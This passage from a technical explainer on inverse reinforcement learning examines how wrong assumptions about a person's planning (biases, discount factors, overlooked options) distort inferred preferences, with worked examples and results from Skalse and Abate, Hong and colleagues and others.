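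They also apply the theorem to two biases, a false belief about how the environment works and a wrong discount factor. In both cases, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the bias. For the discount factor, the limit is:

divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

The constants can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, the divergence could be as high as 667. If θ is a reward between 1 and 4, the squared error can't exceed 9, so the theorem gives no useful bound here unless c is very large. Experiments are needed to show whether such errors are small in practice.

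### Lava, lunar landers and ten people

Hong and colleagues first simulated agents on three small grids. The agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or head for a more distant goal worth 3, past squares of lava that would trap it. Thirty per cent of the time, it moved in a direction it hadn't chosen. The observer knew every reward except the value of the goal.

Some agents underestimated how often they would slip, so they were too willing to risk the lava. Others discounted the future too steeply and favoured the waypoint too much. As the researchers increased either bias, the assumed and true policies diverged further and the inferred value of the goal became less accurate, but the error was always small when the divergence was small. On one grid, the reward error grew faster with the false belief about slipping than it did on the others. The divergence also grew faster there, so it predicted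 the error better than the size of the false belief did.

They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was from how the craft flew. Some simulated pilots misjudged how much the engines would accelerate the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning to fly.

Ten people also played the game, and the researchers trained a single policy to imitate their pooled flights. This policy tended to crash the craft before it had moved far enough sideways, apparently because people didn't allow properly for gravity. The observer began with a model of a near-optimal pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed the human policy into this model. The observer's estimate of the pad's position became more accurate as the model approached the human policy, with no sudden large errors.

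This is encouraging, but the test was an easy one. Each intermediate model was a blend of the near-optimal pilot and the correct model, so it could be wrong only in the direction of the near-optimal pilot. A model that assumed some other bias might have done worse. Pooling the flights also hid differences between the ten players. In every experiment, the observer had to infer only one number, while real preferences involve many.

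### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function and ask which errors in the planning model can never lead the observer astray. They first used two pass-or-fail tests. On the easier test, the inferred reward function must have the same best policies as the true one. On the harder test, it must also rank all other policies in the same order. In 2023, Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which agents each standard model can misdescribe and still be certain to pass:

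| Assumed planning model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent's likeliest action is always the best one | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong degree of randomness only |
| Optimal | None | None |

Suppose a man has three routes home and likes the park best, the road second and the bus least. He takes the park half the time, but an advertisement at the bus stop catches his eye, so he takes the bus on 30 per cent of days and the road on 20 per cent. A Boltzmann observer correctly infers that he likes the park best, but wrongly infers that he prefers the bus to the road. If the advertisement led him to take the bus on most days, the observer would get his favourite route wrong too. Systematic errors often mislead the observer about the best option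 in this way. For example, someone who puts off a worthwhile task until the deadline takes the worse action on most days.

A wrong β doesn't change the ranking because it only rescales the inferred rewards. Villin and colleagues point out that the same holds for maximum causal entropy experts. An expert who is twice as consistent as the learner assumes looks like one who cares twice as much. These results assume that the observer has seen the whole policy. When the observer has seen only one step, as in the two-shop example, the choice of β matters a good deal.

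The optimality model is not robust to any error about how the agent chooses, because it assumes that every action the agent takes is the best available and every action it never takes is worse. If the agent chooses in any other way, the observer will misidentify the best actions for some reward function.

### How far apart are two reward functions?

In 2023, Skalse and Abate also found that no standard model passes either test if the observer has the discount factor or the transition probabilities wrong. They added that if these were nearly right, the inferred ranking would presumably be similar to the true one. Checking this required a measure of how different two reward functions are. They use the STARC distance, which they had developed with several colleagues. To compute it:

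1. Apply whatever potential shaping and redistribution make the reward function R as small as possible. Its size, ‖R‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Call the result c(R), a function unrelated to the number c above.
2. Divide c(R) by its size to get s(R), so that scale no longer matters. If c(R) is zero, leave it alone.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the distance between the two results:

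d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The distance ignores exactly the changes that leave the ranking of policies the same. For someone who repeatedly chooses between three drinks, the first step just subtracts the average reward:

| Coffee | Tea | Water | STARC distance from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 1 |

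A distance of 1 means that the two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders. If the distance is small, an assistant that switches to a policy with higher inferred reward can't lose much true reward, relative to the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies.

Someone who is indifferent between all policies is exactly 0.5 away from anyone who isn't. An observer who ignores the behaviour and always answers "indifferent" is therefore never off by more than 0.5.

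Skalse and Abate use this distance to define robustness. Let f be the assumed planning model and g the agent's real one, so that f(R) is the policy the observer expects from an agent with reward function R. Then f is *ε-robust to misspecification with g* if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε. The observer infers R₁ when the truth is R₂, so this limits the error.
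2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε. The model has to be reliable when it is correct.
3. The model f can produce every policy that g can, so the observer never sees behaviour that he considers impossible.
4. f and g are different.

The optimality model fails the second condition for small ε in all but the most trivial environments. Hyperbolic discounting causes a similar problem. Skalse and Abate proved that even an observer with the right model generally can't identify the best policy from the behaviour of agents that discount hyperbolically.

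An error in the Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy model is tolerable only if the real agent behaves as the assumed kind of agent would with a slightly different reward function. Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee for imperfect experts under much the same assumption, that a nearby reward explains the expert's behaviour.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for every continuous planning model, a policy close to the model's prediction does not guarantee that the inferred rewards are close to the true ones, however close the policy is. A model is continuous if a small change in the rewards makes only a small change in the policy. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational woman with β = 2 values tea at 5.01 and coffee at 5. She chooses tea 50.5 per cent of the time. If a slight bias lowers that to 49.5 per cent, the observer concludes that she prefers coffee. Her policy has moved by only one percentage point,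 but the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is 1.

This example is less alarming than its STARC distance suggests, because she loses only 0.01 each time an assistant brings her coffee. STARC registers a complete reversal because it removes the scale of the rewards, and with it how little she cares which drink she gets. Skalse and Abate agree that rewards very close to zero are unlikely and not too concerning by themselves. But they show that requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't remove the problem, because shaping can make rewards larger without giving any more reason to choose one option over another, as the 5 that both drinks share does here.

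### Almost the right discount factor

An error in the discount factor can be more serious. Suppose the road is now worth 5 to the man who walks home by the road or through the park. Under a plain reward function, the reward is 0 for entering the park and 2 for getting home from it. Potential shaping with γ = 0.90 and a potential of 1,000 for the park changes these rewards to 900 and −998.

| Reward function | Value of the park route at γ = 0.90 | Value at γ = 0.89 |
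|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| Shaped | 1.80 | 11.78 |

Suppose the man has the shaped rewards, so he loves going into the park and hates what follows, and his discount factor is 0.89. He normally goes through the park, since 11.78 is more than 5. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.90 calculates that someone with those rewards would take the road. The observer therefore rejects the true reward function and infers a different one, perhaps a simple fondness for the park.

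The extra 10 comes from a mismatch in the shaping. With γ = 0.90, shaping adds 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition. At γ = 0.89, only 0.89Φ(s′) − Φ(s) would cancel out along the path. What remains is:

(0.90 − 0.89) × Φ(s′) = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

This is a spurious reward for entering the park. If the error in the discount factor is only 0.001, a potential of 10,000 produces the same spurious reward, so no error is small enough to be safe for all reward functions.

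Skalse and Abate prove the general version, which covers any planning model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, including all the standard ones. If such a model's discount factor is wrong by any amount, it can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, unless the agent's actions never affect where it goes. An observer can guarantee 0.5 without looking at any behaviour, by always answering that the agent is indifferent. Published estimates of how steeply people discount vary fairly widely, so an observer can hardly avoid some error in the discount factor.

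They prove the same for transition probabilities, with redistribution in place of shaping. In the bakery queue, suppose the observer thinks the chance of getting a coffee is 0.80 when it is 0.81. A woman with a reward of 5 for getting coffee and 0 for leaving without it has an expected reward of 4 using the observer's figure and 4.05 using the real one. Another woman has a reward of −196 for getting coffee and 804 for leaving without it. Her expected reward is also 4 using the observer's figure, but −6 using the real one. The first woman should join the queue and the second should stay out of it, but because of an error of one percentage point, the observer calculates the same expected reward for both.

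### Why the two answers differ

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions considered | A family in which one value of θ fits best | All of them, unless the observer has reason to restrict the set |
| Measure of error | Distance between parameters | Difference in how the rewards rank policies |
| Cases that count | The average over possible records of behaviour | The worst case over reward functions |

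The positive theorem and the discount-factor theorem never apply to the same problem. If the observer considers rewards that differ only by potential shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour, the log probability of each action is constant across those rewards instead of curving downwards. Then c is zero, and Hong and colleagues' upper bound on the error becomes infinite. They exclude this case by assuming that a single value of θ fits the behaviour best. An observer who is unsure only of the goal's value can't make a mistake like inferring a reward of 900 for entering a park.

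Skalse and Abate object that the assumption of a single best fit is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. In the drinks example, the rewards (10, 6, 2) and (20, 12, 4) are 11.8 apart even though they rank every policy the same way, while (0.1, 0, −0.1) and its opposite, (−0.1, 0, 0.1), are only 0.28 apart. Finally, they call strong log-concavity an opaque condition and say that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether to expect it in typical cases.

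Hong and colleagues accept much of this. They list the single best fit and the distance measure among their work's limitations. They also warn that someone who relies on their theorem when log-concavity fails could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it. They defend log-concavity by pointing out that many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments.

The negative theorems also have a weakness, since a single counterexample makes a model count as non-robust even if it works for most reward functions. The counterexamples above need someone whose reward is 900 for walking into a park, or 804 for leaving a bakery with nothing. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the theorems may not apply if the observer can rule out such reward functions. For instance, if only one transition in the environment has any reward, a wrong discount factor can't change which policies are best.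 Skalse and Abate also describe a probabilistic version, in which the inference is within ε of the truth at least 95 per cent of the time if three conditions hold: the true reward function has a 95 per cent probability of belonging to some set, the observer always chooses from that set when a reward function in it fits the behaviour, and the model is ε-robust on that set.

In Bayesian inverse planning, the prior limits potentials by making large ones less probable. If it practically rules out potentials larger than 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor creates a spurious reward of at most 0.1 per step. If it allows potentials of 1,000, the spurious reward can be 10. Watching the agent in a single environment doesn't reveal which limit is right, for the same reason that the posterior stopped narrowing in the park example. The size of the error therefore depends on the observer's assumptions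 about what people could want as well as about how they plan. A tighter prior limits the error more, as long as it doesn't exclude the true reward function.

It is hard to say how tight those assumptions can be for human preferences. People do dread things they choose to do and enjoy the relief afterwards, which is potential shaping, though on a far smaller scale than in the counterexamples. The discount-factor theorem is a good reason to distrust an inference from a prior that treats all reward functions alike, but a much weaker one when the prior describes people reasonably well.

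*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups of researchers for the claim that inference can be highly brittle when the planning model is wrong, including in continuous-control tasks. Hong and colleagues' worst-case theorem supports that claim, but the errors in their continuous-control experiments stayed small.

### How much harm do ordinary biases do?

The theorems don't establish how badly a typical human bias would mislead a typical observer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this in *Human irrationality* using simulated agents, because experimenters can't assign biases to real people or check what they truly want. They created 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. Each agent had one of eight kinds of irrationality, such as optimism, short-sightedness or Boltzmann noise, to varying degrees. The observer computed the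 exact posterior over the reward functions from up to 30 actions.

They scored the observer by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. An observer who gives all 64 reward functions equal probability scores 4.16. One who becomes confident in a wrong answer and gives the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores 6.91, which is worse than learning nothing.

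When the observer knew the agent's exact bias, seven of the eight kinds of bias had some degree at which the observer learned more than from a perfectly rational agent. The exception was a bias in how agents perceive gains and losses. The comparison used the most favourable degree of each bias, and extreme degrees usually made inference harder, so the result doesn't mean that biased people's preferences are generally easier to infer.

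A rational agent may act the same way whatever its preferences, so watching it may not reveal them. In one grid used by Chan and colleagues, a rational agent always takes a detour round a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer square is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted agent goes to the nearer square if it is worth 1, so an observer can infer the square's value from the agent's route. Chan and colleagues also prove that in some environments rational behaviour carries no information about the rewards, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies them completely.

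They found the same effect in a driving simulation, where the observer had to infer which of four reward functions a driver had. When drivers looked only three steps ahead, some left the road to overtake and others merged between two cars, depending on how much they cared about speed. The observer's log loss was 0.69. When drivers looked seven steps ahead, they all merged, and the log loss was 1.383. Guessing among four equally likely reward functions gives 1.386, so the observer learned almost nothing from the better drivers.

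The observer's ignorance of the agent's bias caused far more error than the bias itself. When he assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 and the agent had some other bias, his estimate was often worse than his prior. Suppose a short-sighted agent goes to a small reward nearby because a larger one is more steps away than it plans ahead. A Boltzmann observer assumes that the agent has weighed both rewards, and infers that the nearer one can't be much smaller than the other. Each additional trip to the nearer reward makes him more confident.

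An approximate model of the bias recovered much of the loss. In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but had its strength wrong still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was also better than ignoring it. This was true when the observer modelled agents that planned a fixed number of steps ahead as discounting steeply, and in the reverse case. These models helped even though the two biases differ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) proves that no discount factor, even after rescaling, reproduces the weights that a planner with a limited depth gives to future rewards.

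These results give some support to the more hopeful view, since a roughly right model usually gave better inferences. They also show that the Boltzmann model may not count as roughly right. The observer still made large errors, even though he considered only a short list of modest reward functions, which ruled out the extreme counterexamples of Skalse and Abate.

Some researchers have since tried to improve the Boltzmann model by varying β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this with human feedback used to train AI systems, where people judge a system's responses. Earlier methods used one β throughout or lowered it in situations where people tend to err. The paper argues that lowering β for a whole situation also discards the judgements of people who avoided the error there, so it adjusts β according to the response. This can reduce the weight of biased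 judgements, but it still requires a way to identify them.

### Options the person never considered

Observers can also be wrong about a person's options, as with the woman who can't climb stairs. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

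Suppose the robot assumes β = 2 and starts out thinking it equally likely that she prefers the flashy packet by 1 or the cheap one by 1. When she buys the flashy packet, the probability that she prefers it rises to 0.88. If the robot knew that she had considered only that packet, the probability would stay at 0.5.

Freedman and colleagues tested several versions of this error on four simulated grids with lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among those available to her, while the robot assumed a different set. They compared the policy the robot learned with the one it would have learned if it had assumed the right set. The table shows how much true reward was lost because of the mistake, so a negative number means the mistake increased the reward.

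| Routes available to the person | Average loss |
|---|---|
| All the routes the robot assumed, and others | 0.04 |
| Only some of the routes the robot assumed, including the best | −0.04 |
| Some the robot assumed and some it didn't, including the best | −0.001 |
| Only some of the routes the robot assumed, without the best | 0.228 |
| Some the robot assumed and some it didn't, without the best | 2.059 |

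The median loss was zero in every row, so the mistake usually made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the largest of which was 24.7. In the worst kind of case, both routes available to the person were bad, and she picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's model left out the worse route she had rejected. All the alternatives it included were shorter and had less lava than the one she took, so the robot inferred that she preferred long routes with as much lava as possible.

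The first two losses cancel exactly. If the person would choose the same route from either of two sets, confusing the first set with the second does as much harm as the reverse confusion does good, so the expected loss is zero when both confusions are equally likely. A particular robot will usually be wrong in one direction, so its user can't rely on this cancellation.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming too many options, since this makes the disastrous case less likely. But these tests used random sets of options, and people have reasons for overlooking options. In a further test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, because people tend to take "goal" to mean the end. The robot also considered routes that never reached the goal. The best route avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere, so the person never thought of it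 and demonstrated a long route through lava. Here the robot's longer list of options caused the error, and the resulting loss was 0.666, about three times the average for random sets of the same type.

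## Can a good fit to behaviour show that the planning model is right?

A wrong planning model can badly distort the inferred preferences, so an observer has good reason to test the model. Comparing its predictions with what a person does checks only the predicted actions. Nobody can observe the person's rewards directly to check the inferred ones, and Steinhardt and Evans warn that an algorithm optimized only to predict actions can easily infer the wrong values. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

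In simulations, researchers set the rewards themselves, so they can measure how accurately a method infers the rewards as well as how well it fits behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) compares two methods that start from the same estimate of an agent's policy but work out the rewards differently. In the test with the least data, the mean squared error in the rewards was 2.60 for one method and 0.91 for the other, so a good estimate of the policy did not guarantee good estimates of the rewards.

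### What a narrow posterior measures

The woman in the earlier example values the café 1 unit more than the bakery but, because of a bias, goes there 80 per cent of the time instead of the 73 per cent that the Boltzmann model predicts with β = 1. Suppose an observer assumes that model and considers only two possible differences in value, 1 unit (the truth) and 1.5 units. With a difference of 1.5, the model predicts 82 per cent, which is closer to what she does. If the observer starts with equal priors, the odds are 3.3 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer after 100 choices with 80 per cent for the café, and about 140,000 to 1 after 1,000 choices in the same proportion.

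The odds grow so quickly because the logarithm of a likelihood is a sum, with one term for each choice. Over many choices, the average term settles down to a fixed number for each candidate. The gap between two candidates' totals therefore grows in proportion to the number of choices, n:

log posterior odds of R₁ over R₂ ≈ log prior odds + n × (D₂ − D₁)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour that a reward function predicts. Here it is 0.0129 for the true reward function and 0.0010 for the wrong one. The observer's prior adds a fixed amount to the log odds, so enough data will outweigh it, unless the prior gave one of the candidates a probability of zero.

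Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result for independent observations. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the candidates with the smallest divergence, whether or not any of them is true. The steps of a journey aren't independent, but Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extended the result to sequences like these. His main condition is that each candidate's average log likelihood per step approaches a limit as the number of steps grows. He also requires the prior to suit the process that produces the data, so a sensible prior alone doesn't guarantee that the posterior will converge.

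If the observer allows any difference in value, the posterior narrows around 1.39, which predicts exactly 80 per cent. After 100 choices, a 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.90 to 1.88 and still includes the true value of 1. After 10,000 choices, it runs from 1.34 to 1.44, so the observer is almost certain of a range that excludes the true value, despite correctly predicting how often she makes each choice.

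The width of the interval can misstate even the uncertainty about the best-fitting value. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that, with enough data, the posterior is approximately a bell curve centred in the right place for estimating that value, but possibly with the wrong width. In their example, a statistician estimates an average from measurements that he assumes have a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 0.5, his 95 per cent interval is wider than necessary and almost always contains the best-fitting value. If it is 3, the interval contains that value only 49 per cent of the time. The observer who counted each of Alice's days of procrastination as separate evidence was overconfident in a similar way.

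Berk also showed that the posterior may never settle if several candidates fit equally well. Suppose a woman has no preference between the café and the bakery and goes to each half the time, but the observer considers only two hypotheses, that the café is worth 1 more to her or that the bakery is. With β = 1, each visit to the café multiplies the odds that she prefers it by e, and each visit to the bakery divides them by e. If she happens to go to the café 55 times in 100, which is not unusual, the odds are 22,000 to 1 that she prefers it. Some months later the bakery may be 10 visits ahead, and the observer will then be just as sure that she prefers the bakery.

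### A reward function for every policy

These observers had few candidates to choose from. If the observer allows any reward function, he can fit the Boltzmann model to almost anything. Skalse and Abate point out that every policy that gives each action a positive probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function. To find one:

1. In each state s, turn the observed probabilities into Q-values. The constant c(s) can be any number.

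   Q(s, a) = log P(a | s) / β + c(s)

2. Work back from the Q-values to the rewards, using the same formula as ValueWalk.

The first step ensures that the Boltzmann formula gives back the observed probabilities.

The woman who buys a gym membership and then doesn't exercise shows how misleading the result can be. She is a naive hyperbolic discounter, to whom the whole plan looks worth 1 before she joins and exercising looks worth −1 once she has. Suppose she also makes random slips, with β = 2.2. An observer who assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with the same β can explain everything she does:

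| | The woman herself | The Boltzmann explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising, then for the benefit | −16, then 30 | −1 in total |
| Probability that she buys | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability that she then exercises | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the Boltzmann explanation, she likes having a membership card and dislikes exercise. The observer could watch a thousand women like her and predict their behaviour correctly every time. But if he acted on the preferences he inferred, he would give her a card and spare her the exercise she joined for.

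He also can't test the discount factor here, because the rewards in the right-hand column produce the same behaviour at any value of γ. He can't test β either, because a different β only rescales the rewards.

The construction requires her choices to depend only on her current state. If she exercised on exactly every tenth visit, the observer could see that her choices weren't independent random draws. But he could then add the number of visits since she last exercised to his description of the state and repeat the construction. An action she never takes has probability zero, which has no logarithm, so strictly the result doesn't cover it. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat such an action as merely very unlikely.

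The same is true of the maximum causal entropy model, under which the observer can always use the logarithm of each action's probability as the reward for that action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that no other reward function can fit the behaviour better, although this reward function only restates the behaviour.

The paper therefore distinguishes the reward that the model implies from the agent's own reward, which it calls the "structural reward". Its method estimates the policy, then adds a condition, such as that doing nothing is worth zero, to select one of the many reward functions that fit. If the agent doesn't follow the maximum causal entropy model, this still gives exactly one reward function, but it may not be the agent's own. The paper's guarantees that the error shrinks with more data apply only to estimates of the reward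 implied by the model. They would also hold for the woman with the membership card, so more data would make the estimate of how much she likes the card more precise, even if that estimate is wrong.

### The same problem in economics

Economists had already found this problem in *dynamic discrete choice* models, which describe people who repeatedly choose between a few options and take the future into account. In these models, each choice also depends on random influences that the economist can't see. Under the usual assumption about these influences, the models are mathematically the same as maximum causal entropy.

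*Structural estimation of markov decision processes* (Rust, 1994) and *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) showed that choices alone don't reveal the discount factor. To infer utilities, the economist's term for rewards, Magnac and Thesmar require the economist to specify in advance the distribution of the hidden influences, the discount factor and the utility of one reference option. Economists usually just pick a discount factor.

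Some economists try to learn the discount factor by finding a difference that affects someone's future but not their present. Suppose two workers have the same job and pay, but one will qualify for a pension next year. If that worker is less likely to resign, it must be because he cares about next year. This inference assumes that the pension doesn't affect how much the two enjoy their work today, which is called an *exclusion restriction*.

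In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) showed that each such restriction gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. The equation may have more than one solution, so a restriction generally narrows down the discount factor without determining it. A model of people with present bias needs at least two restrictions because it has two unknown discount factors. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) includes a three-period version. Its first restriction uses second-period choices, which depend on the product of the present-bias factor and the ordinary discount factor. The second restriction adds first-period choices to help separate the two factors.

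Abbring and Daljord found that exclusion restrictions also rule out some patterns of choice that the unrestricted model allows. An economist who sees one of those patterns knows that something in the model is wrong.

### What it takes to refute a planning model

The counting argument for partial identifiability also shows when behaviour can contradict the Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy model. The figures are for ten states with four actions in each:

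| Assumption about the rewards | Independent probabilities the observer can measure | Numbers he can adjust to fit them | Can the model fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reward for each action in each state, one environment | 30 | 40 | No |
| Reward depends only on the current state, one environment | 30 | 10 | Yes |
| Any reward for each action in each state, but the same in two environments | 60 | 40 | Yes |

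In the last two rows, most possible policies don't fit any permitted reward function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* expresses the two-environment case as a set of equations, one for each action in each state. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 equations but only 20 unknowns, the values of the ten states in each environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments identify the rewards, unless no reward function fits both policies. In that case, the observer knows that at least one of his assumptions is false.

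A poor fit can show the observer that one of his assumptions is wrong, but it is harder for him to find out which one. Suppose he assumes that a gym membership card is worth nothing to the woman in itself, so buying one has a reward of −1, the fee. She rarely exercises, so under the Boltzmann model exercising must be worth less to her than going home. Buying the card then leads to nothing she wants, and with β = 2.2 she should buy it about 10 per cent of the time, but she buys it 90 per cent of the time. The observer has to reject either the Boltzmann model or the assumption that the card itself is worthless to her, since she may like to think of herself as a member of a gym.

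Observing her in a second environment doesn't settle this without an assumption about her preferences. Suppose another gym sells the same card for the same fee but will be closed until the card expires. She should buy this card too if she wants it for its own sake, but not if she really plans to exercise. If she doesn't buy it, the observer can again conclude that the Boltzmann model is wrong, or he can decide that she enjoys owning a card only when she could use it. To rule out the second explanation, he would have to assume that the card is worth the same to her at both gyms.

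Passing such a test is also weaker evidence than it seems. If part of the situation changes regardless of what people do, as the weather does, observing them in more environments will never fully determine their rewards. For example, someone may be much happier on sunny days, but this affects all their options equally, so it never changes their choices. In practice, the observer may also be unsure whether two environments differ enough for the test, because small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change whether they appear to.

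### Comparing planning models

An observer who has several planning models can compare them with Bayes' rule in the same way as he compares reward functions. The *marginal likelihood* of a planning model is the probability it gave to the observed actions before the observer knew the rewards:

P(actions | planning model) = Σ P(actions | reward, planning model) × P(reward | planning model)

The sum runs over all the reward functions he considers, and over values of β or k if he doesn't know them. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is called a *Bayes factor*.

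The comparison can rule out a planning model that predicts the behaviour badly under every permitted reward function. Suppose Alice faces a series of tasks like her nine-day one, with the same rewards of −1 for working and R for finishing, and always does the work on the last day. If R is more than 1, a Boltzmann-rational Alice is as likely to work as to wait on each of the first eight days, so she would rarely get to day nine. If R is less than 1, she may well wait that long, but then she probably won't do the work. Whatever R and β are, the probability that she leaves a task until the last day and then does it is at most 4.3 per cent. Ten such tasks in a row would practically rule out this model. But if work becomes less unpleasant as a deadline approaches, the Boltzmann model can explain the pattern perfectly, so the result of the comparison depends on which reward functions the observer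 permits.

Even when two models both fit the behaviour, the Bayes factor may strongly favour one because of the priors over rewards. Suppose the woman makes no random slips, buys a gym membership every month and never exercises. If she is a naive hyperbolic discounter, the benefit of exercise must be worth between 27 and 32 to her. If she doesn't discount at all, she must want the membership card for itself. Suppose the observer gives rewards of that kind a prior probability of 0.05.

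| Prior for the benefit of exercise | Marginal likelihood, naive planner | Marginal likelihood, no discounting | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 to 1 for the naive planner |
| Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 500 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 to 1 against the naive planner |

The wider prior spreads its probability over many values that would have led to different behaviour, so the naive model assigns a lower probability to what she did. Watching her for another hundred months won't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that she will carry on as before. The observer therefore has to decide how much people could plausibly value exercise before he can decide how they plan.

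The doughnut shop example depended on priors in the same way. Temptation ranked low as an explanation of a single walk because it works only if the rewards fall within a narrow range. The probability that the agent preferred the vegetarian café also varied with the prior for noise.

### Ninety-nine dull days

A nearly right planning model can also predict behaviour less accurately than a badly wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she simply enjoys boring tasks will predict her actions correctly on 99 per cent of days. An observer who understands her goal and how the work leads to it would be right every day, but small errors about how she pursues it could easily bring that observer's accuracy below 99 per cent.

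The same thing can happen to the likelihood. Suppose the first observer gives boring work a probability of 0.99 every day. The second has the right goal but slightly underestimates her persistence, so he gives whatever she does a probability of 0.94 each day, including day 100. The likelihoods for the whole period are:

- enjoys boring work: 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01 = 0.0037
- works for the goal: 0.94¹⁰⁰ = 0.0021

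The data favour the wrong explanation by 1.8 to 1. After ten such projects, the ratio is more than 350 to 1. The first observer makes one serious mistake per project, on the day that reveals what she wants, but the second observer's small mistakes on the other 99 days add up to more.

The available data often make the problem worse. Steinhardt and Evans note that internet services mostly have short snapshots of many people and rarely follow one person for long. An observer who sees one random day from each of a hundred such projects will see about one goal achieved, with nothing to connect it to the boring work on the other days.

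Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour has more detail than this. Someone studying for an exam chooses particular topics and practises what she finds hardest, while someone who just enjoys studying probably wouldn't. An observer who understands the goal should be able to predict these details and so achieve a higher likelihood. They call the objection reasonable, but reply that researchers have expected this kind of advantage before and been wrong. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, with words grouped into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Yet language models built on such trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated a sentence as a sequence. The tree structure helped only in cases too rare to affect the overall score much, such as when one word depended on another much earlier in the sentence.

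The analogy shows only that a model with the right structure can fit behaviour worse than one with the wrong structure, and the objection may well hold for someone whose behaviour the observer can see in detail. But the observer then has to model all that detail correctly, which gives him more chances to make small mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that he could focus on the predictions most closely tied to the rewards, such as what she does on day 100. He would first need some idea of which actions reveal what she wants.

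A change in her situation would do more to tell the two explanations apart. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the first observer expects her to carry on with the boring work, and the second expects her to take the shortcut. So even an observer who only wants to predict people's behaviour has a reason to get their goals right, since the wrong explanation eventually leads to bad predictions.

Some wrong explanations of a person's behaviour would keep making good predictions. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. He may be in denial about the risks, or he may believe that he would start again whatever happened. If we assume that Bob values smoking, we can correctly predict what he would do in a wide range of situations, including many he has never faced. Steinhardt and Evans nevertheless think that an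 AI system helping Bob shouldn't offer him cigarettes. They argue that standard inverse reinforcement learning would not identify what he values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations. People who conclude that Bob doesn't value smoking rely on knowledge of addiction and of what people care about, which they didn't get from Bob's choices.

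## Can a preference for simple explanations pick out the true preferences?

Bob may value smoking, or he may smoke only because he is bad at acting on what he values. To choose between these explanations, an observer could try Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this rule wouldn't lead the observer to the right answer. They prove most of the steps in their argument, but an essential one is a conjecture.

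### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer knows exactly how the environment works and what the person would do in every state. The observer would learn nothing more by watching for longer, but still has to infer the person's reward function and planning model.

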